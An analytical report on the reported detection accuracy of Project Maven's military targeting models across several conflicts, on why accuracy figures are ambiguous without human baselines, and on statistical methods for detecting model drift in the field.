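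She told The Wire China that the models could not recognise tanks, which were a change in the mix of objects, or objects in snow, which was a change in the images. She said they also could not distinguish a working tank from one with its turret blown off. That made them useless for battle damage assessment, which means checking whether a strike has worked. Fixing this requires a separate label for wrecks and examples of them, not just more pictures of intact tanks.

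The scores recovered slowly after the algorithm vendors retrained the models on new satellite images. By May 2022 the corps was frequently passing "points of interest" to the Ukrainians, a phrase that avoided the legal meaning of "target". Kraus reports that the corps sent 70 on some days and 267 on the busiest. Those counts don't measure how many of the points were correct.

Manson's book gives another low figure, which others have repeated. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven AI Rollout in Somalia Was Followed by a Threefold Rise* (2026), a summary of an article in The Intercept, reports that the first generation of models had detection accuracy below 30% "in new terrain with uncertain conditions", and at times below 10%. It does not name the country. Bureau of AI's *Project Maven AI detection preceded a 2019 U.S. strike in Syria*, an entry in a register of AI incidents, repeats the figure, and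 readers could mistake it for a measurement made in Syria. Both took the figure from The Intercept, which took it from the book, so all three accounts rest on one source. The figure may also be a restatement of the Philippine or Ukrainian one.

| Place | When | What the models looked for | Reported result | Who gave it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Middle East, site undisclosed | December 2017, first few days | People, cars, types of building, in ScanEagle video | Right about 60% of the time | Government Executive |
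| Same site | December 2017, just over a week in | Same | Right around 80% of the time | Government Executive |
| Somalia | From December 2017 | People and vehicles in drone video | More than half of detections wrong | Kraus, from Manson's book |
| "New terrain", country not named | First generation of models | Not stated | Below 30%, at times below 10% | Bot Mutiny, from The Intercept, from Manson's book |
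| Philippines | Before 2022 | Not stated | 30% or lower | Manson, to The Wire China |
| Ukraine | Early 2022 | Tanks and other objects, some in snow | 10–30% before retraining | Manson, to The Wire China |
| Western Pacific | Since 2023 | Chinese vessels | No figure; short of what anyone would want | Manson, to The Wire China |
| Iran | 2026 | Not stated | No figure | – |

These numbers may not measure the same thing, so plotting them as one line would be a mistake. "More than half of detections wrong" refers to precision. "Right about 80% of the time" may also refer to precision, or to the share of objects that were named correctly. A "detection score" could be either of these, or some blend with recall.

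### Chinese ships

In 2023 the Maven effort began collecting many images of Chinese vessels and training models to find boats. By Manson's account the work went well enough that in the summer of 2025 the military showed General Dan Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, that an algorithm could recognise a Chinese destroyer, though she told Bateman that it could do so sometimes. A destroyer is one of the larger moving objects that a military model has to find, and open water is a plain background, so a successful demonstration is weak evidence of how the algorithm would perform on fishing boats, in crowded straits or in bad weather. Manson told The Wire China that "accuracy is not where anyone would want it to be", despite all the new data.

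The camera is part of the problem. Some of the models have to work on small drone boats with a single lens, and a drop of spray on it can make the algorithm lose track of a ship. More pictures of destroyers taken through a clean lens will not prepare a model for that. Boats with several lenses would be less affected, so changing the boats may be part of the solution.

It was also hard to get Maven's algorithms onto the drones. They arrived late, and drone makers said their own computer vision was good enough and they didn't need Maven's. Manson understands that Maven still has the strongest store of images, so she wonders how accurate the companies' models can be. Her doubt is reasonable, but neither side appears to have publicly released scores that would settle it.

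Some planners would accept these errors at sea. People argued to Manson that a wrong detection there mostly wastes a weapon, while in a city it kills civilians, and that most ships left in a declared war zone would be hostile anyway. Manson pointed out that this depends on merchant and fishing crews having had enough warning and time to leave. The argument also doesn't address the risk to the navy's own ships, which look more like a destroyer than anything else in the area does.

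### The Iran war

The United States has used Maven on what Manson calls an unprecedented scale in the war that began on 28 February 2026. US Central Command reported striking 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. The total had passed 7,800 by late March and 12,000 by early April. According to CSIS, the Maven Smart System helped strike the first 1,000, ten times as many as was possible before the system. An NGA official told Manson that computer vision had raised the number of targets a day from fewer than a hundred to a thousand, and that large language models had since raised it to five thousand.

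None of these is an accuracy figure. Central Command has acknowledged using a variety of AI tools without naming Maven. Manson's reporting identifies the Maven Smart System, with both its vision models and Anthropic's language model Claude. The vision models detect possible targets in images, and Claude speeds up the steps that follow. Some of the targets will have been on lists before the war, while others were moving or newly found, and the number first detected by a vision model is not public. Outsiders also cannot check how well the models performed on Iranian launchers or over mountains that still have snow in early March. NGA has made a general claim that its Maven models match or beat human performance, but it gives no figure for Iran.

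One strike in this war killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. Press reports citing US officials attribute it to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI, and the Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026). Palantir has said there is no evidence that its software was at fault. Outdated intelligence suggests stale records, which are a different fault from drift. "Over-reliance on AI" is too vague to show whether a vision model was involved, so the strike should not count as an example of drift unless the Pentagon's findings provide evidence of it.

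### The Airwars analysis

Airwars, a British group that tracks civilian harm from air strikes, has counted alleged US strikes in Somalia since 2007. On 18 November 2026 it published Shabibi's *Maven's dawn* (2026), which compares the two years before Maven reached Somalia with the two years after. The Intercept ran the same analysis under the headline *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*. According to Bot Mutiny, alleged strikes rose from 64 to 153 and the minimum number of civilians killed rose from 25 to 79. Airwars found reports of dead or injured civilians in roughly one in seven strikes before Maven arrived and more than one in five afterwards.

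Most of the rise in deaths comes from the rise in strikes. At the earlier rate of 25 deaths in 64 strikes, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 people. That accounts for 35 of the 54 additional deaths, and the remaining 19 reflect a higher toll per strike. The share of strikes that harmed civilians rose from one in seven (about nine of 64) to a little over one in five (somewhat more than 30 of 153). With numbers that small, a gap of this size could easily be chance.

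The bigger difficulty is that other things changed around the time Maven arrived. Shortly before, President Trump had designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". Until then, a strike there had required near certainty that the target was present and that no civilian would be harmed. The administration loosened those rules, let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes, and made more use of private contractors. Each of these changes would be expected to produce more strikes, and probably more civilian deaths, even without AI. Shabibi names these factors and, since the military does not disclose which strikes used AI, calls it "nigh impossible" to establish AI's role across a large enough sample of cases.

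Manson's account of Baledogle weakens the link further. If the operators disconnected the software soon after it arrived, then Maven was in Somalia for part of the "after" period but nobody was using it. A better test would compare strikes that Maven aided with strikes that it didn't, in the same months and under the same rules, but the list needed for this is classified.

The civilian casualty counts are disputed. In early 2020, US Africa Command maintained that its operations in Somalia had caused two civilian casualties in more than a decade, a woman and a child killed in a strike near El Buur in April 2018 (The Intercept, 2020). By that count, the two periods would have zero and two civilian deaths. But the command's internal documents listed seven reports of attacks that allegedly killed or wounded at least 18 civilians in the first half of 2019 alone, a year for which it acknowledged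 no civilian harm. Airwars' minimum is more believable, though it depends on how many deaths are reported in the local press and on social media.

Shabibi correctly concludes that there is no evidence that Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. The comparison gives no more support to the idea, suggested by the Intercept headline, that Maven caused the extra deaths. It also doesn't measure detection accuracy in either period, so it can't show whether the models drifted.

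During the 2019 raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria, Maven detected a vehicle near the village of Barisha that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. The attack killed two men and maimed a third, Barakat, who told NPR that they were farm workers driving home from an olive press. The US military rejected his claim of harm and never released the results of a second review. If his account is right, the detector correctly marked a vehicle but people misjudged the men inside, so a model with perfect precision and recall would have led to the same strike.

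### How much rests on one reporter

Every accuracy figure in the table comes from Manson, except the two percentages from December 2017. Kraus credits her with hundreds of interviews, and she spoke with Cukor every Friday for a year. But she has said he never shared operational details with her, so the figures presumably came from other people, whom she does not identify in the interviews. Kraus also raises the possibility that military sources sometimes gave her a curated view.

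If the figures came from people who built Maven, the low ones are probably the most reliable part of the record, because those people had little reason to invent scores of 10% in Ukraine. They had more reason to stress the recovery that followed, but she gave no number for it and said only that scores "started to come back up".

Her accounts differ in places. She told The Wire China that the ship-finding work had become "so good" that the military demonstrated it to General Caine, but told Hendrix that the process "didn't go very well". Both can be true, since the first remark is about the model and the second is about the attempt to put it on drones, but either one quoted alone would mislead. Accounts of where Maven was first used also differ. The 2017 press report places the first trials in the Middle East, Kraus writes in a review that the team met its end-of-year deadline in Somalia,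 and Shabibi, citing Manson, writes that Maven entered Iraq, Syria and Somalia in the same month. These were probably separate deployments. In that case the 80% from one and the "more than half wrong" from another do not contradict each other, but they don't give a single figure for how good Maven was in its first year.

Manson also described drift to Bateman as a tendency of algorithms "to become less accurate with usage over time". Her best examples, the failures in the Philippines and Ukraine, don't fit that description.

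## What the accuracy figures measure

The public figures for Maven range from below 10% to 80%, and most accounts call them accuracy. Accuracy can be measured in several ways for a model that searches images, and the same model can score 80% by one measure and 7% by another. Any score is also hard to judge without knowing how well people do the same job, and there is little public information on that beyond one comparison from the Army's 18th Airborne Corps.

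### What "60% accurate" could mean

*Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy* (2025) defines accuracy as the probability that a system produces an acceptable response to an input from a given distribution. A percentage alone does not specify which responses count as acceptable or which images the testers used.

Suppose an official tells a unit that its model is 60% accurate on tanks. If the figure is recall, the model marks 60 of every 100 tanks and misses the other 40. The unit can't treat unmarked ground as clear, because a convoy crossing it may meet tanks the model missed. Recall doesn't measure how many rocks and trucks the model wrongly marks as tanks.

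If a 60% figure is precision, six in ten of the objects the model marks as tanks are tanks. An analyst who checks every mark loses some time on the other four, but an operator who doesn't check may fire at them. Precision doesn't measure how many tanks the model misses. A model that makes only five marks and gets three right has a precision of 60%, even if it leaves 97 tanks unmarked.

The figure may also come from a test on cropped images, like the radar tests of vehicle types, in which the model has to name the vehicle but not find it. A score of 60% is poor if the only labels are "tank" and "truck", since guessing would get 50%, but it is much better than chance with 40 vehicle types.

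Naming scores also depend heavily on the choice of test images. In *Robust SAR ATR on MSTAR with Deep Learning Models* (2022), models trained only on simulated radar images named 75% of the MSTAR vehicles correctly, against 95% for an earlier model trained on real ones. But the earlier model was trained and tested on exactly the same vehicles, with the same backgrounds. When the researchers trained on real images of one T-72 and tested on other T-72s, accuracy fell from 93% to 72%, below the 77% that simulated training achieved for the T-72. The size of the drop also depends on the model, since the best methods now score far higher on MSTAR's own test of unfamiliar versions.

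Accuracy, in the textbook sense, is the share of all decisions that are right, including decisions that nothing is there. This measure is nearly useless for search. An area of 1,000 square kilometres divides into 100,000 squares 100 m wide. If 100 of those squares contain a tank, a model that never marks anything is right about the other 99,900, so it is 99.9% accurate.

Some researchers avoid the problem by reporting more than one figure. *Deep Learning for Recognizing Mobile Targets in Satellite Imagery* (2020) gives an accuracy of 89% and a precision of 81% for a detector of excavators. Many of its false detections were ground graders, which look similar. After the researchers trained the model to treat graders as a separate class, accuracy rose to 95% and precision to 91%.

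### A search over 1,000 square kilometres

The numbers in this example are invented. A model searches 1,000 square kilometres that contain 100 tanks, first in conditions that suit it and then in conditions that don't.

| | Good conditions | Poor conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 80% | 30% |
| False detections per square kilometre | 1 | 10 |
| Tanks marked | 80 | 30 |
| Tanks missed | 20 | 70 |
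| False detections in total | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Precision | 7.4% | 0.3% |
| Marks to check for each tank found | 13.5 | 334 |

One false detection per square kilometre amounts to more than 12 for every tank the model finds, because most of the area has no tanks. At 0.3 m per pixel, that rate is one mistake in about 11 million pixels. In poor conditions recall falls by nearly two-thirds, and the number of marks an analyst has to check per tank rises about 25-fold.

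Precision also depends on where the unit searches. If all 100 tanks are parked within 10 square kilometres and the unit searches only there, in good conditions the model marks 80 tanks and makes 10 false detections. Its precision is 89%, although its recall and its rate of false detections haven't changed. Testers who choose images because they contain tanks will therefore measure a higher precision than a unit should expect in a wide search. Recall and false detections per square kilometre are better figures for search, because neither depends on how much empty ground surrounds the targets.

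An early Maven figure is hard to interpret without knowing where the system was searching. More than half of its detections in Somalia were wrong, which could be a bad result over a crowded town or a very good one over hundreds of square kilometres of empty bush.

### The 18th Airborne Corps comparison

The best-known comparison of Maven with people comes from "AI Warfare Is Already Here", an article by Katrina Manson that Bloomberg published on 28 February 2024. As commentators usually quote it, soldiers of the 18th Airborne Corps correctly identified a tank 84% of the time, and Maven about 60%, or less than 30% in snow. Manson told Hendrix that the corps had given her an unclassified demonstration of the Maven Smart System in about 2023. So this comparison, like most of the regional figures, reached the public through her.

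*U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting*, a summary of Bloomberg's reporting by the education company DeepLearning.AI, gives the 84% and 60% figures, but for "objects", not tanks. It gives no figure for snow and reports only that Maven's training data emphasised deserts and that the system's success rate drops elsewhere, so the snow figure has weaker support than the other two. The snow figure is also close to the 10–30% that Manson later gave for Ukraine in early 2022, and both may describe the same episode.

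The 60% figure matches the score from the first days of Maven's trials in December 2017, but the earlier score was for an easier task, so the match isn't evidence that Maven made no progress in six years.

The public accounts omit most of what a reader would need to interpret the gap between 84% and 60%, including the number of images. If the test had 25 images, the soldiers got 21 right and Maven got 15, and the true rates could plausibly lie between 65% and 94% for the soldiers and between 41% and 77% for Maven. With 1,000 images, the uncertainty would be two or three percentage points either way.

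The type of imagery is also unknown. A tank that is obvious in video from a low drone may be a smudge in a satellite image. It is also unclear how long the soldiers had for each image, and the task is harder with ten seconds than with ten minutes. The accounts don't cover false detections either, which matter because a soldier who answered "tank" every time would correctly identify 100% of the tanks.

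The most important unknown is whether the soldiers also took the test in snow. If they scored 84% in snow too, the weakness is in the model, and training it on snowy images should help. If they dropped to 50%, the gap between the soldiers and the model would be about the same as before, which would suggest that snow mainly makes tanks hard to see. In that case a different sensor, such as radar, might help more than retraining.

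Even if soldiers are 24 points better, Maven could still be worth using. If both scores are recall and Maven's misses are independent of the soldiers' misses, together they would find 1 − 0.16 × 0.40, or about 94% of the tanks. If Maven finds only tanks that the soldiers would have spotted anyway, the total stays at 84%. The published percentages are consistent with both cases.

### The missing human baseline

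Maven's developers struggled to measure their algorithms' accuracy, partly because they had no human baseline, Manson told The Wire China. They also argued that software and people weren't directly comparable, because software could scan areas too vast for any person to cover and then flag objects for a person to check.

People could not search everything, and they search badly when they do it for hours. Bateman and Manson includes an account of five people who watched drone video all day and still missed a lot. A score from a short test on still images would overstate how well they did.

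Software that covers more ground saves time only if it makes few enough false detections. Suppose an analyst needs two minutes to search a square kilometre by eye and ten seconds to check a mark. In the invented example, searching the whole area by eye would take 33 hours. In good conditions, checking the model's 1,080 marks takes three hours and finds 80 tanks. In poor conditions, checking 10,030 marks takes 28 hours and finds 30. An analyst who can find more than about a third of the tanks by eye would therefore find more per hour without the model in poor conditions.

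The developers' argument is not a reason to skip a baseline for the final check. Deciding whether a marked object is a tank is identification, and testers can give people and models the same images to identify. If an analyst is right about 84% of marks, whether or not they are tanks, then checking the 1,080 marks would approve about 67 real tanks and 160 other things. Most real false detections are probably easier to reject than the 84% figure implies, since few rocks look much like tanks, and a baseline would measure how much easier.

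Testers can also measure a human baseline for search, as long as they account for time. They could give analysts a smaller area with known tanks in it and record how many they find, how many false detections they make and how long they take. The most useful comparison would be between analysts with the software and analysts without it, because that is the choice a unit faces. According to the National Academies' *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023), a study for the Air Force, users will always judge an AI system against how well the job went before it arrived. If nobody has measured that earlier performance, users have to rely on memory.

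CSET reports that General Michael Kurilla, who then led the 18th Airborne Corps, judged progress by how efficient targeting became. With the Maven Smart System, about 20 people matched the performance of an Iraq war targeting cell with more than 2,000 staff. Army leaders hope to reach 1,000 high-quality decisions an hour, counting both the targets they choose and those they dismiss. At that pace, a cell of 20 would have 72 seconds of one person's time for each decision, so a human baseline for the cell should come from people working about that fast rather than from experts with unlimited time.

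"Human accuracy" also varies with who takes the test and how. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), a machine-learning textbook, cites three experiments in which people misread 2.5%, 1.51% and 2.37% of handwritten digits. For ImageNet, a set of labelled photographs, the usual figure for human error was 5.1%. A more careful study later found that no model matched the strongest human labeller until 2020.

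Published baselines for overhead images can have the same problem. In *Overhead MNIST* (2021), people correctly named about 85% of 1,270 small images, while a neural network scored 96% on its test images of objects such as planes and storage tanks. The researchers acknowledge that the people had no previous experience. Trained imagery analysts might have narrowed or closed the gap.

The official claim that Maven's models "meet or exceed" human performance is difficult to assess. *AI in Military Decision Support Systems*, a 2024 research report, traces it to a speech in May 2024 by Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, then director of NGA, ten weeks after the Bloomberg article reported that soldiers performed much better than the models. Both could be right, since they may concern different models, images or tasks, and the official claim alone covers detection, classification and tracking. But NGA's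 page gives no score for the models or the people. Unless the agency has since built the baseline that Maven's developers lacked, the claim has little evidence to support it.

### What a usable report would contain

A commander deciding whether to rely on a model needs counts for a stated place, sensor and season, and counts for people tested under the same conditions. In the table's invented example, a model and a team of analysts each search satellite images of 400 square kilometres of snow-covered farmland. The images have 0.5 m pixels, and the testers know the positions of the 200 tanks in the area.

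| | Model, confidence cut-off 0.6 | Four analysts, two hours each |
|---|---|---|
| Tanks marked | 120 of 200 (60%) | 150 of 200 (75%) |
| Plausible range for that share | 53–67% | 69–81% |
| False detections | 900 (2.25 per square kilometre) | 40 (0.1 per square kilometre) |
| Precision | 12% | 79% |
| Marked tanks given the right type | 90 of 120 (75%) | 135 of 150 (90%) |

Someone could truthfully describe this model as 60%, 12% or 75% accurate. A reader can calculate all three figures from the counts and see that the analysts did better on each. The model might still be useful, for example if it finds some of the 50 tanks that the analysts missed. A third column of counts for analysts who use the model would show whether it helps them.

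The report would need a similar table for each type of object, because a good score on tanks may hide a bad one on launchers. *Left shifting analysis* recommends this kind of breakdown. It also recommends comparing accuracy on the training and validation data with accuracy on data from the expected operating environment. A commander could then see how much accuracy the model had lost in snow, and whether the analysts had lost as much.

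Splitting the results into smaller groups makes the accuracy figure for each group less certain. In *Overhead MNIST*, people named 50 of 60 helicopters correctly, or 83%, but with so few images the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 72% to 91%. Testers may have only a handful of examples of a rare launcher.

Even the ranges in the table are too narrow if the tanks aren't independent examples. If the 200 tanks stand in five columns of 40, each on a different road and in different light, a model that fails on one column may miss all 40 tanks in it. The test then covers only five situations, so a usable report would include the number of separate places and days as well as the number of tanks.

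## Automatic monitoring for drift

A test report covers one place, sensor and season, and a fielded model may be used outside all three within weeks. The unit then needs a warning that the report's accuracy figures no longer apply, usually before it has any labeled data from the new conditions. Software can't measure accuracy without labels, so most monitoring tools track something else, such as image brightness or the model's confidence scores, and raise an alarm when it changes.

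### From reference set to alarm

The first step is to choose a reference set, the stored images or model outputs with which the software compares new ones. *Automatically detecting data drift in machine learning classifiers* (Ackerman, Raz and colleagues, 2021) uses a data set on which the model worked satisfactorily and which resembled the data expected in use. The whole training set may not meet that standard. If it includes a few snowy images on which the model does badly, new snowy images will resemble part of the reference set and may not set off the alarm. A reference set from one desert month, by contrast, will set off the alarm in every other season. A separate reference set for each condition in which the model passed its tests avoids both problems.

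Monitoring software reduces each new image or detection to one or more numbers and compares those from a window, such as a day or 200 images, with those from a reference set. If the difference exceeds a threshold, the software raises an alarm. Someone then has to look at the images to find the cause, which may be snow, a dirty lens, a new software version or chance.

DataEval's *Monitor shifts in operational data*, a tutorial for a Pentagon-funded software library, demonstrates these steps on everyday photographs. The reference set is 5,717 photographs, and a standard network turns each one into 512 numbers. Of 5,823 new photographs, the first 40% are unaltered and the rest have random noise added, as if a camera had developed a fault partway through. The software splits the new photographs into five windows and calculates each window's distance from the reference set. The alarm limit, which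 is set from normal variation within the reference set, is 0.0088. The first two windows scored 0.0063 and 0.0003, and the last three scored between 0.098 and 0.106, so the alarm first went off in the third window, where the noise began.

This was an easy case, with more than 1,100 images in each window and noise that altered nearly all of the 512 numbers. Even so, another of the tutorial's tests came close to a false alarm. The test trains a second model to tell new images from reference images and scores it from 0.5 (guessing) to 1 (perfect). The first clean window scored 0.62, which was below the tutorial's alarm limit of 0.65 for windows but above the 0.55 limit it used for the full set of images.

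Drift is harder to detect in small windows of images. Almansour and Tonguz (2026), in *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models*, trained networks to classify scenes in one collection of aerial images and then tested them on another. One network's accuracy fell from 98.2% to 84.4%. They then ran drift tests from two software libraries on windows of 16, 32 and 64 shifted images. The tests generally raised more alarms as the windows grew, although one worked consistently with only 16 images. They counted alarms only on shifted windows, so the results don't show how often the tests raise false alarms.

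Larger windows also take longer to fill. A drone that sends one usable image a minute needs over an hour to fill a window of 64. Video supplies 64 frames in about two seconds, but they all show nearly the same ground, so they give a drift test little more information than one image would.

### Metadata and image statistics

The easiest signal to monitor is the metadata attached to each image, such as its time, location, sensor, altitude and viewing angle. Software can compare these with the conditions under which the model passed its tests. In the Air Force experiment that General Simpson described, the sensor and the angle both changed, so a metadata check could have raised an alarm before the program processed any images. It would also detect a move from the desert to the Philippines. It can't detect changes that the metadata don't record, such as decoys, cages on turrets, early snow and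 spray on a lens.

Statistics of the image itself, such as brightness, contrast and sharpness, fill part of this gap. A common way to compare them is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. For every brightness level x, the software finds the share of images darker than x in the new window, F(x), and in the reference set, F_ref(x). The test statistic is the largest gap between the two shares:

KS = max over x of |F(x) − F_ref(x)|.

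Suppose 30% of the reference images are darker than a certain level, but 75% of the new ones are. The largest gap between the two sets at any brightness level is then at least 45 percentage points. With 1,000 reference images and 50 new ones, a gap above about 20 points would arise by chance less than 5% of the time, so the software raises an alarm.

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions, is most sensitive to changes in the middle of the range, according to *Distribution Shift*, the DataEval library's guide to its methods. For a slowly ageing sensor, the guide recommends the Cramér–von Mises test, which adds up the squared gaps across the whole range. For rare extremes, such as unusual light, it recommends the Anderson–Darling test, which gives more weight to the ends of the range.

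None of these tests measures how much the change affects the model's performance. In the search-and-rescue tests, for example, image contrast barely distinguished smoke from dust, which was far more damaging.

### Distances between learned features

A neural network turns an image into a list of numbers, called features, that describe its content better than brightness or contrast do. Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares all the features of new and reference images at once, so it can detect changes in how features vary together that comparing them one at a time would miss.

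It starts from a measure of similarity between two images, exp(−d²/2σ²), where d is the distance between their feature lists and σ sets how quickly similarity fades with distance. Identical images score 1 and very different ones score near 0. The formula is then:

The squared maximum mean discrepancy (MMD²) is the average similarity among reference images plus the average similarity among new images, minus twice the average similarity between a reference image and a new one.

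If the average similarity is 0.60 among reference images, 0.60 among new images and 0.59 between the two groups, MMD² is 0.02. If snow reduces the similarity between the groups to 0.35, MMD² rises to 0.50. To set the threshold, the software mixes the two groups, splits them at random many times and recalculates MMD² for each split. It raises an alarm if the real value is higher than, say, 95% of the random ones. The amount of computation grows with the square of the number of images, because the formula compares every pair.

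*Concept Drift Detection and Adaptive Retraining of Malware Classification Models* (2026) notes that the same two sets of samples can pass or fail a drift test depending on the features used to represent them. A network trained on everyday photographs may produce features that barely change when radar texture does. Features of a whole image mostly describe the ground, since a tank may cover only 200 pixels, so they should change with snow or jungle but probably not with a new cage on a turret. DataEval also offers features for each detected object, which would be more sensitive to changes in the vehicles but leave out every object the model failed to detect.

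### Confidence scores

Changes in the model's own confidence can also serve as a signal. This has the advantage of ignoring some harmless changes, because a shift in lighting that doesn't affect the model's output won't cause an alarm. One measure is entropy,

H = −Σ p log p,

where p is the model's confidence in each possible label. Entropy is zero when the model puts all its confidence in one label and highest when it divides its confidence evenly.

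DataEval's *Detect drift with prediction uncertainty* tests for drift without labels, using the prediction entropy of a detector trained on everyday objects. The software measures the difference in entropy between two groups of 200 everyday photographs and uses it as a baseline for normal variation. A third group of everyday photographs differed by 0.20 times the baseline and raised no alarm. Drone images of open sea differed by 3.43 times the baseline and raised an alarm. The change from street-level photographs to aerial images of the sea is much larger than a targeting model would usually encounter from one month to the next.

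Small changes are harder to catch. In one of the 2021 experiments by Ackerman and colleagues, images of a type absent from training had to make up about 7% of the total before a confidence test detected them in at least half of the simulated runs. A new type of launcher could be important to a unit but appear in far fewer than 7% of its images.

Ackerman and colleagues also found that confidence can rise when unfamiliar objects appear, so a monitor should look for changes in both directions. If a model is wrong but as confident as before, the signal doesn't change. Simpson's program was confident even when most of its answers were wrong, and a confidence monitor might well not have raised an alert. A monitor that uses only the displayed detections also can't detect missed objects. DataEval's tutorial records candidates with confidence as low as 5%, which would include some objects not shown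 to analysts.

Another method is to check whether the detector gives consistent results. *Cumulative Consensus Score* (2025) describes making slightly altered copies of each image, running the detector on all of them and measuring how well the marked boxes overlap. On two public sets of photographs, the score agreed in direction with F1, an accuracy measure that needs labels, more than 90% of the time. This method should catch a detector that has become erratic, but it is less likely to catch one that misses the same tank in every copy.

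### Detection rates

Software can count detections by type and compare the mix with the past. Suppose a model's detections in a region are normally 70% trucks, 20% tanks and 10% launchers. In a new window of 200 detections, the expected counts are 140, 40 and 20, but the model marks 120, 60 and 20. The chi-squared test adds up the squared differences, each divided by the expected count:

(120 − 140)²/140 + (60 − 40)²/40 + (20 − 20)²/20 = 12.9.

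With three types, chance alone gives a value above 6.0 only 5% of the time, so this value would cause an alarm. The test is meant to compare true labels, but Seldon's *Drift Detection*, the documentation for another software library, suggests monitoring the model's predictions as a substitute in the field.

A daily count of detections works best as a drift signal when the number changes wildly. It would have shown the flood of false detections that glare caused in the search-and-rescue tests. When the change is smaller, the software can't distinguish a change in the model's performance from a change in the enemy's behaviour. Twenty extra tank detections may be reinforcements, decoys or rocks mistaken for tanks. A fall in truck detections may mean that snow is hiding the trucks from the model or that the drivers now travel at night.

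A unit can check for drift by counting detections at a site where it already knows what is there, such as its own vehicle park in the same region. A sudden drop there suggests a problem with the model or the images. But the test covers only the unit's own vehicles, and Shaya's radar experiments suggest that a model can do well on common types while failing on rare ones.

### Checking a labelled sample

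The only direct check is to label some new images and count how often the model is right. If its accuracy was p₀ in testing and the unit wants to detect a fall to p₁, the number of labelled objects it needs is about

n = [(1.96 × √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₀ − p₁)]².

The 1.96 limits the chance of an alarm to 5% if accuracy hasn't changed. The 0.84 gives an 80% chance of an alarm if it really has fallen to p₁. For a fall from 80% to 60%,

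n = [(1.96 × 0.40 + 0.84 × 0.49) / 0.20]² ≈ 36.

To detect a fall in accuracy from 80% to 60%, the unit needs to check 36 cases, and it would raise an alarm if the model were right on 24 or fewer. Detecting a fall from 80% to 75% takes about 530 cases, because the difference is a quarter as large and the required sample size grows roughly with the inverse square of the difference.

The work this takes depends on whether "accuracy" means precision or recall. An analyst can measure precision by checking a random sample of the model's marks, but measuring recall requires someone to find tanks without using the model. The table assumes ten seconds to check a mark, two minutes to search a square kilometre by eye and one tank in every ten square kilometres, as in the invented search example.

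| Fall in accuracy | Labelled objects needed | Time, if precision | Area to search and time, if recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% to 50% | 17 | 3 minutes | 170 km², 6 hours |
| 80% to 60% | 36 | 6 minutes | 360 km², 12 hours |
| 80% to 70% | 137 | 23 minutes | 1,370 km², 46 hours |
| 80% to 75% | about 530 | 1.5 hours | 5,300 km², 177 hours |

A unit can therefore check precision every day but will rarely check recall, even though analysts are less likely to notice a missed tank than a false detection. It could reduce the work of checking recall by searching only areas where tanks are common, but the result would then apply only to those areas.

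The formula also assumes that the labelled objects are independent and that the unit chose them at random. Tanks in the same convoy are not independent. If analysts label only the marks they investigated for a mission, the sample will probably favour clear images and high scores, and the model will look better than it is.

### False alarms

Software that repeats a test with a 5% chance of a false alarm will produce many false alarms. Over a year of independent weekly tests, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95⁵², or 93%. Ackerman and colleagues (2020) calculated that the chance over 81 tests is about 98% if each test uses new data and 23% if each adds one observation to the same growing sample.

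A change-point model can monitor a vision model's confidence scores for drift. After each new score, the software tries every way of splitting the record into "before" and "after" and finds the split with the largest difference. It raises an alarm if that difference exceeds a threshold, which increases over time to keep the risk of a false alarm constant. The split also gives an estimate of when the change began, so analysts know which detections to recheck.

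Even a low rate of false alarms can be too high for a busy system. Ackerman and colleagues suggest that one false alarm in 5,000 observations may be a more suitable standard than one in 100. At that rate, a monitor checking a model that processes 2,000 images a day would still raise a false alarm every two and a half days on average.

*When Drift Detectors cry Wolf* (Singh, 2026) measured false alarms on tabular data about people's incomes, not on images. Singh drew a batch of records from unchanged data for each of 30 simulated days. The population stability index, which compares histograms, raised an alarm on all 30 days with 50 records a day, on about 12 days with 150, and on fewer than two with 200. It probably raised so many alarms with 50 records because each of the histogram's ten bars then held only about five, so chance alone made the bars uneven.

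MMD averaged less than one false alarm in 30 days, but it almost never detected a real change, even when Singh raised people's ages by 20 years. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test detected the larger changes on up to 90% of days. MMD may do better on images, because snow or noise changes most of an image's features together, while Singh altered only one of the table's 14 columns. Singh also reports that a stricter threshold for multiple tests reduced false alarms, but the paper's full results list the same number with and without it.

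When a window is very large, a test can detect a difference that is statistically significant but too small to matter. One of DataEval's tests therefore calculates significance as if the window held at most 75 images.

A correct alarm may still be useless if the change is harmless. Images of the first green fields of spring, for example, may differ greatly from the reference set without affecting how well a model finds ships. *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) criticises existing monitors for raising alarms over such changes. It proposes a method, D3M, and proves that it flags harmful changes and tolerates harmless ones under certain assumptions about how the data change. An enemy trying to deceive the model may cause changes that violate those assumptions.

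### Monitoring in a war

True labels may take days to arrive, if they arrive at all. A unit may learn that a "tank" was a decoy only when another sensor or a ground patrol examines it. *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* (2026) assumes that the true label of a radar echo generally cannot be observed in use, so it tries to estimate the error rate from unlabelled echoes and the original training data. Such an estimate may be the best a unit has during a battle, but it needs checking against true labels afterwards.

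Some imagery never leaves the aircraft or boat that captured it. A small drone may run the model on board and send back only its detections, because the link is too narrow for images or an enemy is jamming it. The drone could also send a summary of each image. A list of 512 features takes about 2 kilobytes, compared with about 3 megabytes for an uncompressed colour image of a million pixels. Headquarters could use these summaries to raise a drift alarm, but staff there would need the images to investigate the cause or label a sample. The drone would therefore have to save a random selection of images for someone to collect when it returns, and any images on a drone that didn't return would be lost.

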